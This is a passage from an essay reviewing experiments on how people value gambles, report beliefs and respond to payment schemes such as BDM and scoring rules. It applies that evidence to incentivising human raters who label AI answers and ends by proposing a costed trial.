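Some evidence also supports Bernheim and colleagues. People gave the uncertain outcome as their main reason in about 50% of choices when they had taken the gamble, but in only 26% when they had taken the sure amount. If risk simply made the comparison difficult, those percentages should have been closer. The follow-up question also offered only two answers, and the one that 74% picked sounds more thoughtful. Both kinds of doubt are probably present. Either way, a person can doubt a choice for reasons that don't make it wrong.

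Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence is not a reliable sign of a mistake. They say nobody had proposed it as a general way to detect mistakes, but admit that some of their earlier wording was imprecise. When they concluded that a common form of impatience about money was a mistake, they relied on low confidence and three other kinds of evidence: inconsistent repeated choices, similar behaviour in tasks without delays, and stronger effects when the task was made more complex.

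They suggest a middle ground, in which unusual choices made with low confidence reflect imperfect information. Two people might both be unsure which of two gambles to take. One knows exactly how much risk she can stand but can't work out which gamble suits her. The other can do the sums but isn't sure how much risk she can stand, so she picks the best gamble given that doubt. A perfect calculator could improve the first person's choice, but it could improve the second person's only by learning more about her tastes.

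A rater may be in the second position when she can't tell whether she prefers a brief answer or a thorough one. Her pick is then a reasonable guess, like the uninformed valuations in Camara and colleagues' model. It may still be a mistake, even though she handled her doubts well, because she might prefer the other kind of answer after using both for a week.

### Gambles with the risk taken out

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) made the pattern test prominent. People saw a set of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter paid the average of all 100 boxes, so this set always paid $22.50. Each person valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between each set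 of boxes and a series of increasing dollar amounts.

With lotteries, people typically overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and do the reverse with losses, a tendency called the fourfold pattern. They also show loss aversion, giving more weight to losses than to equal gains. Among the 184 people in the main experiment, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries and loss aversion was 80% as strong, even though mirrors involve no risk. People who showed these patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62.

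Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference consists of errors people make because lotteries are hard to value. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 to simplify the arithmetic made little difference. When the participants were students and the pay was five times higher, the fourfold pattern was still 82% as strong in riskless mirrors as in lotteries, though loss aversion fell to 54%. Switching from the list to BDM changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, which is a reason not to treat a BDM answer as a direct measure of what someone wants.

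The main criticism is that many participants may not have realised mirrors were riskless. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid, but still showed the usual patterns in lotteries.

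In an *Initial Reply* (2025), Oprea answers that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell as people got feedback. Even among those who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. The patterns disappear only at the median, which he considers a poor summary of these data. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also holds in this group.

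Careless answers could explain why the average and the median disagree. Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25, 60% of people value every mirror correctly, and 40% pick a row at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall average is $6.50 for a mirror that pays $2.50 and $18.50 for one that pays $22.50. These averages make it look as if people overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, even though the median answer is correct for both mirrors. People who answer at random in both versions would also make answers to the two versions correlate. Banki and colleagues do report very noisy data, with people breaking the dominance rule from the revision experiments 5 to 10 times as often as in earlier studies.

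Bernheim and colleagues could check for confusion directly, because their tables recorded how people understood each riskless copy. In 12% of cases, people described a riskless copy as a gamble. In those cases, they took the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. In all other cases, they took it 53% of the time and the effect was 4 points. People who mistake a riskless task for a gamble will be as cautious as they are with gambles, so their caution is not evidence about whether caution is an error.

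They also ran a version closer to Oprea's format with 1,200 people. Half of them got prominent reminders that the riskless tasks involved no risk. With the reminders, people took the "safe" option 53% of the time, and the common ratio effect shrank to 2 points. They still chose the smaller amount in 27% of tasks, so the tasks remained hard, but their errors no longer looked like risk aversion. They were still just as cautious with real gambles.

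This is strong evidence that the pattern test fails for caution in simple choices. It doesn't quite settle the argument over Oprea's results, which concern different habits and come from valuations instead of choices.

A developer might run a pattern test on raters' preference for long answers by checking whether they also pick the longer answer when it is plainly wrong. If they do, their preference for length elsewhere may look like a careless habit. But a rater who really likes long answers would pick the longer one too, because she would be judging how useful it is while the developer was testing whether she could spot the error. The developer would have to find out what question each rater thought she was answering.

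### When confidence goes with good choices

People's confidence might not show how well they chose, even if they understood every question perfectly. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, prove this for people who make perfect use of what they learn and report their beliefs honestly. They compare three measures: how much a person can expect to gain from her choice, how random her choices are, and how likely she thinks her chosen option is to turn out better. In general, how two situations rank on any two of these measures doesn't determine how they rank on the third.

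One of their examples fits a pair of answers about a headache. One answer gives mild advice that is always worth 1 point to the reader. The other warns of a rare illness, and is worth 100 points to the 2% of readers who have it and nothing to the rest. A rater who can't tell which answer is which picks one at random. She expects to gain

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.02 × 100) = 1.5 points

and is 50% confident that her pick will prove the better one. Once she has read both properly, she picks the warning and expects to gain 2 points. But she is now only 2% confident that it will prove more useful to a given reader. She understands the answers better, chooses better and is much less confident.

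Enke and Graeber ask whether the choice was best given what the person knew, which would avoid this problem if raters took the question as intended. A rater could then be certain about the warning. If she thought instead about how things would turn out and so reported low confidence, a developer who weighted labels by confidence would discard a good label.

Better understanding can also make a rater less consistent. Suppose a rater picks A 90% of the time when A is the better answer, but picks B only 20% of the time when B is better. Training then raises her accuracy on the pairs where B is better from 20% to 40%. If A and B are equally likely to be better, her overall accuracy rises from 55% to 65%. But on pairs where B is better, the chance that she makes the same choice twice falls from 68% to 52%. Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore penalise her for improving.

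Chambers and colleagues also show when the measures move together. If making a task easier only makes people more likely to pick the better option, whichever it is, their expected gain and average confidence both rise. Their choices also become less random, provided they already picked the better option at least half the time in every kind of case. The same condition makes a majority vote improve on one person, and raters who share a misconception don't meet it.

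Confidence is also a sound measure in tasks that reward only being right, such as choosing the correct cooking time, regardless of how much the options differ. Psychologists typically study confidence in tasks like this. For other tasks, Chambers and colleagues suggest asking how much someone would have to receive to switch to the other option, because that reflects both how likely she is to be right and how much is at stake. But a paid rater who never uses the answers would have no reason to ask for much.

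All of this assumes that people draw correct conclusions from what they see, which the pasta rater doesn't.

### Noise that looks like a change of preference

A rater who gives answer A the higher score but picks B in a direct comparison seems to have no settled preference. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the same inconsistency with gambles in 1971, and economists began studying it at the end of that decade. More people favour the safer gamble when they choose between two than when they put a value on each, and many researchers have taken this to mean that people form their preferences as they answer.

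Random error alone could produce such a gap. Suppose 70% of people prefer the safer gamble. If people's choices match their preferences 90% of the time, 66% will choose it. If putting a value on a gamble is harder, and the values people give match their preferences only 60% of the time, 54% will appear to favour it. The difference in error rates would then produce a 12-point gap without any change in preferences.

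In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which gaps between people's choices and valuations noise could explain, then looked at 323 experiments from the older literature and 424 from two recent papers. In 70% to 80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing. But even under the researchers' strictest assumptions, only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones differed reliably from what stable preferences allow.

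That is weaker support for stable preferences than it sounds, because even the strictest assumptions permit half of all possible results. The newer experiments collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a much more sensitive test. The researchers sorted these data into 84 groups and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. They had to assume that tastes and errors are normally distributed, and that assumption may have caused some of the rejections. People were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in about half of the groups, and less cautious in the other half.

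Developers should collect scores and comparisons from the same raters. If separate groups provide them, the two could disagree because of noise, or agree even though individual raters' preferences are unstable.

### When there is no preference to find

Some choices may be neither mistakes nor expressions of value, because the person has no ranking of the two options. Economists call such preferences incomplete. They are hard to detect because a person who must choose will choose something, even without a ranking. If she can leave the choice to chance instead, she may do so because she is indifferent or likes to spread her risks, not because she has no ranking.

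Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, used bets to tell these cases apart. People bet on which of two shapes was larger and could let chance decide between the two bets. They also valued each bet, using a version of BDM that accepts a range. Suppose a person says a bet on the left-hand shape is worth between a 45% and a 55% chance of winning the prize. The experimenter then draws a percentage at random. If it is above 55%, the person gets a lottery with that chance of winning the prize. If it is below 45%, she keeps her bet. If it is in between, a coin toss decides which of the two she gets.

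Someone with definite odds in mind would state a single figure for each bet, and the two figures would add up to 100%. Now suppose a person states 45% to 55% for both bets, and the experimenter draws a 54% chance. By her own answers, she accepts a coin toss between the left-hand bet and the 54% lottery when she could have had the lottery outright. She does the same with the right-hand bet. If she really likes each coin toss at least as much as the lottery, and likes to spread her risks, she should also like an even mix of the two coin tosses at least as much. But one of the two bets must win, so that mix gives her exactly

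½ × 50% + ½ × 54% = 52%

which is worse than 54%. Taking risk aversion or a taste for hedging into account doesn't remove the contradiction. It disappears if she accepted the coin tosses because she couldn't compare the bets with the lottery, and not because she liked them at least as much.

Many of the choices in the experiment fit definite odds. Those that didn't were almost always inconsistent with the common models of people who hold several sets of odds in mind, and often broke much more general rules that any complete preference of this kind should satisfy. Many people did this in some rounds and not in others. They also tended to take longer when they gave a range, which suggests they weren't answering carelessly.

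Everyone in this experiment wanted to win the money, so the gaps were in their beliefs about the shapes. The experiment doesn't show whether people have similar gaps in their tastes, such as between two poems. If they do, the betting theory's assumption that full evaluation reveals a value would fail for those pairs. Larger bets would make raters work harder to find a preference that doesn't exist, and asking them to choose again could produce a different answer without either answer being a mistake.

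### Weighting raters by confidence

The Alignment Project asked whether developers should give less weight to labels from unsure raters. These experiments suggest that a single confidence rating is a poor basis for doing so. It may help with factual comparisons, where only correctness matters, but even there it makes errors worse if the raters who are wrong are the most confident. If 60% of raters choose the wrong pasta answer with 90% confidence and 40% choose the right one with 70% confidence, weighting the votes by confidence turns 60 against 40 into 54 against 28. The fitted reward gap in favour of the wrong answer then grows from 0.41 to 0.66.

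The weights also change what the developer measures on matters of taste. If 80% of raters slightly prefer A and report 60% confidence, while 20% strongly prefer B and report 95%, the weights reduce the reward gap in favour of A from about 1.4 to 0.9. The 80% made no mistake, but they count for less because they care less, which conflicts with giving each rater one vote.

Giving less weight to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy has a similar limit. A developer can measure how well confidence predicts accuracy only on questions with known answers, and people seem to mean something different by confidence when there is no right answer. A rater who can tell when she has answered a physics question wrong may be no better than anyone else at predicting when she would change her mind about a poem.

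Asking why a rater is unsure would be more useful. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that it may be right to set aside choices when people say they didn't understand the options, though they doubt that people can reliably report subtler causes. A rater who found the answers too technical could pass the pair to someone else. A close call should stay in the data, since an even split is evidence under the Bradley-Terry formula that two answers are about equally good. The "unsure" button would be for raters who can't compare the answers at all.

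Developers could also use the description test and ask raters what each answer claims and whether that claim is true. The pasta rater would reveal her mistake by saying that pasta cooks faster at 3,000 metres, however sure she felt. This works only for facts the developer already knows and thinks to ask about.

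## Tests of whether people respond to these payments as theory assumes

A betting scheme combines BDM, which asks people what an option is worth to them, with a scoring rule, which pays them for forecasts. Economists have tested the two parts separately, using snacks, coloured urns and objects with a cash value. A few newer studies have tested simpler payments on people who rate AI output. A payment might make people work harder, report honestly, say how strongly they prefer something or think again, but a payment that does one of these doesn't necessarily do the others.

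### Misreading the rules of BDM

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, used BDM to ask people for a price on an object whose cash value they knew. Many people didn't state that value, although it was the best answer. Cason and Plott blame a misunderstanding of the rules. They suspect that people treat BDM as a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, and warn that such mistakes can look like unusual preferences. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the results.

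Suppose a month's use of a chatbot is worth $6 to someone, and the experimenter draws a price between $0 and $10. If she mistakenly thinks she will pay whatever she bids, her best bid is $3, which would leave her a profit. If she already owns the month's use and mistakenly thinks she will receive whatever she asks for it, her best asking price is $8. An economist who believed both answers would conclude that owning it makes it worth $5 more to her, when it is worth $6 to her either way. The mistake costs her an average of 45 cents as a buyer and 20 cents as a seller, so she may never notice it.

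Adding a bet wouldn't correct this. If all raters state half of what they would pay, a rater who expects this can forecast the halved average and collect her full bonus. In Camara and colleagues' proof, high stakes remove errors because people discover them by evaluating the option. But a rater can evaluate the chatbot thoroughly, learn that it is worth $6 to her, and still bid $3. Developers could at least check for the problem by first having raters price something with a known cash value, though Drichoutis and colleagues' card experiment suggests that many would misprice it.

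### When knowing the bet makes forecasts worse

Paying for forecasts in lottery tickets is supposed to stop people's attitudes to risk from distorting their reports. Economists call the standard version the binarized scoring rule. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested it on students at the University of Pittsburgh. The screen gave the probability that the computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and students only had to report that number. If they reported q, they had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue.

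Suppose the screen shows an 80% chance that the urn is red. A student who honestly reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. The student gives up one percentage point overall for a 15-point better chance of winning if the urn is blue.

Every student heard that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned:

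| What students knew about the bet | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for any report they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description of how the draw worked | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy paid best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the full details tended to move their reports towards 50%. Another group started with only the general advice and then saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. Measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. The calculator reduced misreporting, so people misreported partly because they found it hard to combine the two chances, but much of the misreporting remained unexplained.

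Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the pairs of chances with no mention of beliefs or forecasts. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance. When red had a 20% chance, about half chose a pair closer to the middle. The incentives themselves seem to draw people to the centre. The ordinary quadratic score had a similar problem, with 39.2% of reports false when people were given details of the score, compared with 25.6% when they weren't.

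The pull to the centre also affected beliefs that people had to form for themselves. In an experiment on adding numbers, students estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. Among students with the same scores, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than women's when the instructions left out the details of the bet. When the instructions included them, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. A researcher who saw only the second result might conclude that men and women were equally confident.

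Like hedging, a pull towards 50% could mislead the "surprisingly popular" method but does not directly harm the estimate in BDM-with-betting. However, it may weaken the incentive to learn. Someone who always reports 50% has a 75% chance of the prize whatever happens, so learning more would not improve her chances. A few students described this strategy, and one believed that "leaving each chance at 75% was my best chance". Milder shading weakens the incentive much less. When the true chance was 20% or 80%, reports moved on average about 29% of the way towards 50%. A rater who shaded all her forecasts by that much would still get 92% of the intended gain from moving from 50% to certainty.

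People were most honest when they knew least about their pay. This is awkward for a betting scheme, because raters have no reason to study the question unless they see that a better forecast earns more. A developer could tell raters the size of the prize and that accuracy pays best, without showing them the table of chances. That might preserve honesty, but these experiments can't show whether it would get anyone to do $10 worth of work, because participants were shown the answer.

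### Ratings against prices

If people find BDM confusing, a simpler question might predict their choices better. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) compared three ways of asking how much people wanted various snacks. One group rated each snack from 0 to 4, and their ratings had no consequences. Another group used the same scale, knowing that they might receive the higher-rated of two random snacks. The third group stated a price from $0 to $4 for each snack under BDM. Everyone then chose between pairs of the snacks, and might receive one of the snacks they chose.

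In the laboratory, with about 60 people in each group, the ratings with nothing at stake predicted 78.4% of choices, the ratings with a snack at stake 76.1%, and the BDM prices 71.8%. An online version gave the same order, but with much closer figures of 73.6%, 73.2% and 71.3%. The laboratory group received the more careful explanation of BDM, modelled on Healy's list of simple choices, so poor instructions probably don't fully explain why the BDM prices predicted choices least well.

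The main reason seems to be that people used less of the price scale. In the laboratory, the average price was $1.09, and each person's prices varied much less than other people's ratings did. If someone would pay $1.10 for one snack and $1.00 for another, a small change in either price can reverse their order. When Hascher and colleagues dropped pairs whose values were within half a point of each other, the laboratory figures rose to 84.9% for the ratings without incentives and 82.4% for BDM, a gap that could be due to chance.

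People also spent longer setting prices than giving ratings, so BDM increased effort a little without improving accuracy. It did measure how much a snack is worth in money, which ratings can't. A developer who only wants to know which answer a rater prefers has little reason to use BDM, but using Camara and colleagues' theorem requires values that can be averaged across people.

None of this tests reflection, because people already know whether they like chocolate and they made their final choices minutes after the ratings. But the result shows that people may answer honestly without being paid to, at least when they gain nothing by lying and can answer without effort.

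### Asking how much an improvement is worth

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) apply willingness to pay to AI answers. They first prove that no training method can always find the developer's favourite model from comparisons alone. Suppose one model gives a better answer to a medical question and another writes a better poem. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their comparison data are identical, so any method that uses only those data must pick the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

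The Bradley-Terry formula uses the share of raters who choose an answer to infer how much better it is. It would therefore assign about the same reward gap to correcting a spelling mistake and to replacing dangerous medical advice with safe advice, because nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum add that datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair, so this share cannot be observed.

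Whitfill and Slocum have raters put the better answer on top and enter the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. The money is imaginary. Whitfill and Slocum say that charging raters for answers would be difficult, and they rely on earlier research that found broadly similar valuations for real and imaginary payments. Some raters instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelance raters, made more than 25,000 judgments. They reported that entering an amount added about 6% to 10% to the time each comparison took.

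To train on these amounts, the developer fits the reward model to minimize the squared error between the stated amount and the reward gap between the two answers. If raters give different amounts for the same pair, the best-fitting gap is their average. BDM-with-betting can recover that average, so a developer who trained on amounts could use it.

Whitfill and Slocum put raters on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by how widely those amounts vary. This stops someone who spends freely from dominating the data, but it also gives a person whose amounts run from −$1 to $1 as much weight as one whose amounts run from −$10 to $10, even if the second person really cares ten times as much. As a result, the average of the rescaled amounts is no longer the average value that the theorem covers.

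In the most direct test, raters compared two models that differed on only three prompts, after giving both a choice and an amount for each prompt. Across 401 cases, training on amounts selected the model the rater preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for direct preference optimisation, which used only the choices. The two methods disagreed in just 48 cases. In those, training on amounts was right 91.7% of the time and training on choices 33.3%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either model counted as right when the rater was indifferent.)

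That difference is too large to be chance, but two things may have inflated it. Someone who has just said that three improvements are worth $5, −$1 and −$1 can add up those values when asked which model she prefers. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment, then expanded the one that looked promising.

The evidence from training an actual chatbot is weaker. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and the model trained on choices 51.1%, both close to chance. Weighting each pair by the stated amount raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares answers with those of GPT-4, the win rates were 5.9% and 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results. Training on amounts did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style and slightly better on pairs that differed in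 substance, as one would hope if people pay more for substance.

The method easily measures how strongly raters prefer an answer, but it gives them no new reason to check anything. The pasta rater might say she would pay $4 for the wrong answer, and the reward model would give her mistake more weight. The raters earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreeing with one another, which could also have rewarded shared mistakes. On a small test set, they agreed about 67% of the time.

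### Bonuses and questions with known answers

A more familiar way to get raters to make an effort is to mix in questions with known answers and tie pay to them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who decides how careful to be and a company that sees only her answers to these questions. The company pays her a base fee, plus a bonus if she passes.

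Raters can relax when a test gets longer, so adding questions is a slow way to settle who deserves the bonus. Suppose the pass mark is 80 out of 100 and a rater gets 95% of questions right when she is fully careful. If she relaxes until she gets 88% right, she will still pass about 99% of the time. As the company adds questions, it has to move the pass mark closer to the standard it wants, which keeps some honest raters in danger of failing. Liu and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen bonus, the uncertainty about who passes shrinks only slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if raters didn't adjust.

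In *How Humans Help LLMs*, many of the same researchers compare ways of paying raters by how much a company loses because it can't observe quality directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts this loss to a little less than half if the company pays a single bonus, and to about a quarter if it pays a small amount for every check a rater passes.

Raters must not be able to spot the check questions. Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and compared obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, with ordinary-looking pairs that had a clear answer. With both kinds, people who got every check right were more accurate on the remaining questions than people who missed at least one, but the difference was larger with the ordinary-looking pairs. Those pairs are therefore better for identifying careful raters. The comparison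 didn't vary pay, so it doesn't show that a bonus made anyone more careful.

To find suitable pairs in large numbers, Liu and colleagues use a reward model and keep the pairs on which its confidence is highest. On most of their six datasets, the model agreed with human raters on more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. But a reward model is trained on earlier raters' judgments. If 95% of those raters believed that pasta cooks faster at altitude, the model would give the wrong answer with high confidence, and a rater who correctly disagreed would lose her bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts check the selected pairs, which should catch such errors if the experts look up the facts. Even then, the test covers only easy pairs, and a rater who could recognise them might make an effort only on those.

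When there is no right answer, a company can compare a rater's labels with an expert's or with her own labels on repeated pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that a rater judges some share of the pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If careful people pick the more popular answer 72% of the time, a fully careful rater will agree with a careful expert on about 60% of pairs, and a rater who is careful only 80% of the time will agree on about 58%. Distinguishing between these two raters takes many checks. On three of four real datasets, the researchers estimate that an expert would have to review between 100 and 500 of a rater's labels, even with perfect knowledge of how the population would choose.

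Repeating questions distinguishes careful raters from careless ones faster. If a careful rater repeats her choice 95% of the time, one who is careful on only 80% of the pairs and answers the rest at random will repeat hers 86% of the time. This works only if careless answers are random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would earn a consistency bonus in full, while one who thought about a pair overnight and changed her mind would lose money. The bonus may get more effort from raters who would otherwise answer at random, but it discourages the others from reconsidering their choices.

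### Changing the question instead of the pay

Developers can also change what raters think they are being asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried training people to follow a particular model of preference, rewording the question, and showing people the quantities that determine choices under the model. All three moved people's choices towards the model.

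The aim was to get people to express their values in the form that the training method assumes, without changing those values. This could help when raters disagree because one judges an answer's accuracy and another its usefulness. It doesn't motivate effort as a bonus does, and if the researchers assume the wrong model, training the raters makes all their labels wrong in the same direction. A clearer question would help the developer and the rater who loves the sauce understand each other, but the rater who has the physics wrong would just state the same mistake more clearly.

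### A trial that would settle the matter

A convincing test of BDM-with-betting would need something that participants want, that takes effort to evaluate, and that they tend to misjudge in the same way at first. It would also need a measure of considered preference that doesn't depend on the bets.

Researchers could recruit people who are about to move house and offer them AI-written guides to different parts of the move. Each person would see one of ten pairs of guides. In half of the pairs, the longer guide would contain a costly error that takes about twenty minutes to find with a reliable reference. Each person would say how much more guide A was worth to her than guide B, giving a negative figure if she preferred B, and would keep one of the guides.

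To measure considered preference, a panel of 300 people would spend an hour with both guides and the reference, write down what each guide got wrong, and then value both guides under BDM. They would do this again two weeks later. Half would first read the best case for A and half the best case for B. If the average valuations depended on which case people had read, or changed much between sessions, there would be no settled preference for a bet to elicit.

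Another 1,500 people would be split into groups of 300:

| Group | Payment | Approximate cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value | $5 fee, nothing depends on the answer | $5 |
| BDM | $5 fee, BDM and a flat $40 | $57 |
| Bet on each other | $5 fee, BDM and up to $40 for forecasting the group's average | Up to $57 |
| Bet on the panel | $5 fee, BDM and up to $40 for forecasting the panel's average | Up to $57 |
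| Paid checking | $5 fee, BDM and $5 for twenty minutes with the reference | $22 |

The BDM stage costs about $12 per person, including $10 to trade with. With $42 for each panel member, the trial would cost about $72,000 before staff and recruitment fees. The flat $40 is meant to prevent readers from crediting the bet with an improvement caused by higher pay.

Suppose a typical person's value differs from the average by $4, and the average is equally likely to favour either guide by $2. With prices between −$10 and $10, BDM makes twenty minutes of checking worth about 50 cents, while the time costs $5 at $15 an hour. If the forecasting bonus is $40 minus $2.50 times the squared error in dollars, a person who can't tell which guide is better loses $10 of it on average, not counting losses from chance variation in who is in the group. Checking should therefore be well worth the time for people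 who bet on the panel.

In the group that bets on each other, checking is worth a rater's time only if she expects about two-thirds of the others to check. Comparing the two groups would show whether any failure comes from people's expectations of each other or from the bet itself. If both groups did no better than BDM alone, people probably weren't responding to bets as the theory assumes.

The main result would be how close each group's average came to the panel's. With 300 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 90 cents between groups. The theory predicts a difference of $2 if nobody checks under BDM alone and everybody checks under the bet. The researchers should also record who opened the reference and ask people what each guide claims, because a rater could forecast well without learning anything about the guides. To catch the known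 problems with BDM and with the bet, everyone would first price a card with a known cash value, and only half of the people who bet would see the full table of payoffs.

Testing majority-rule-with-betting would cost more for each person persuaded to check. In the 70-or-30 example, experimenters would have to pay an informed voter about $35 on average to make a $5 check worthwhile, and a voter who read nothing would still earn $30.

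The group paid to check is the most relevant one for most developers. It costs less than half as much per person as the groups that bet, and the researchers can see whether its members opened the reference. If its average came as close to the panel's as the betting groups' averages did, a developer who could supervise raters this way would have no reason to use bets, even if bets worked exactly as the theory says.
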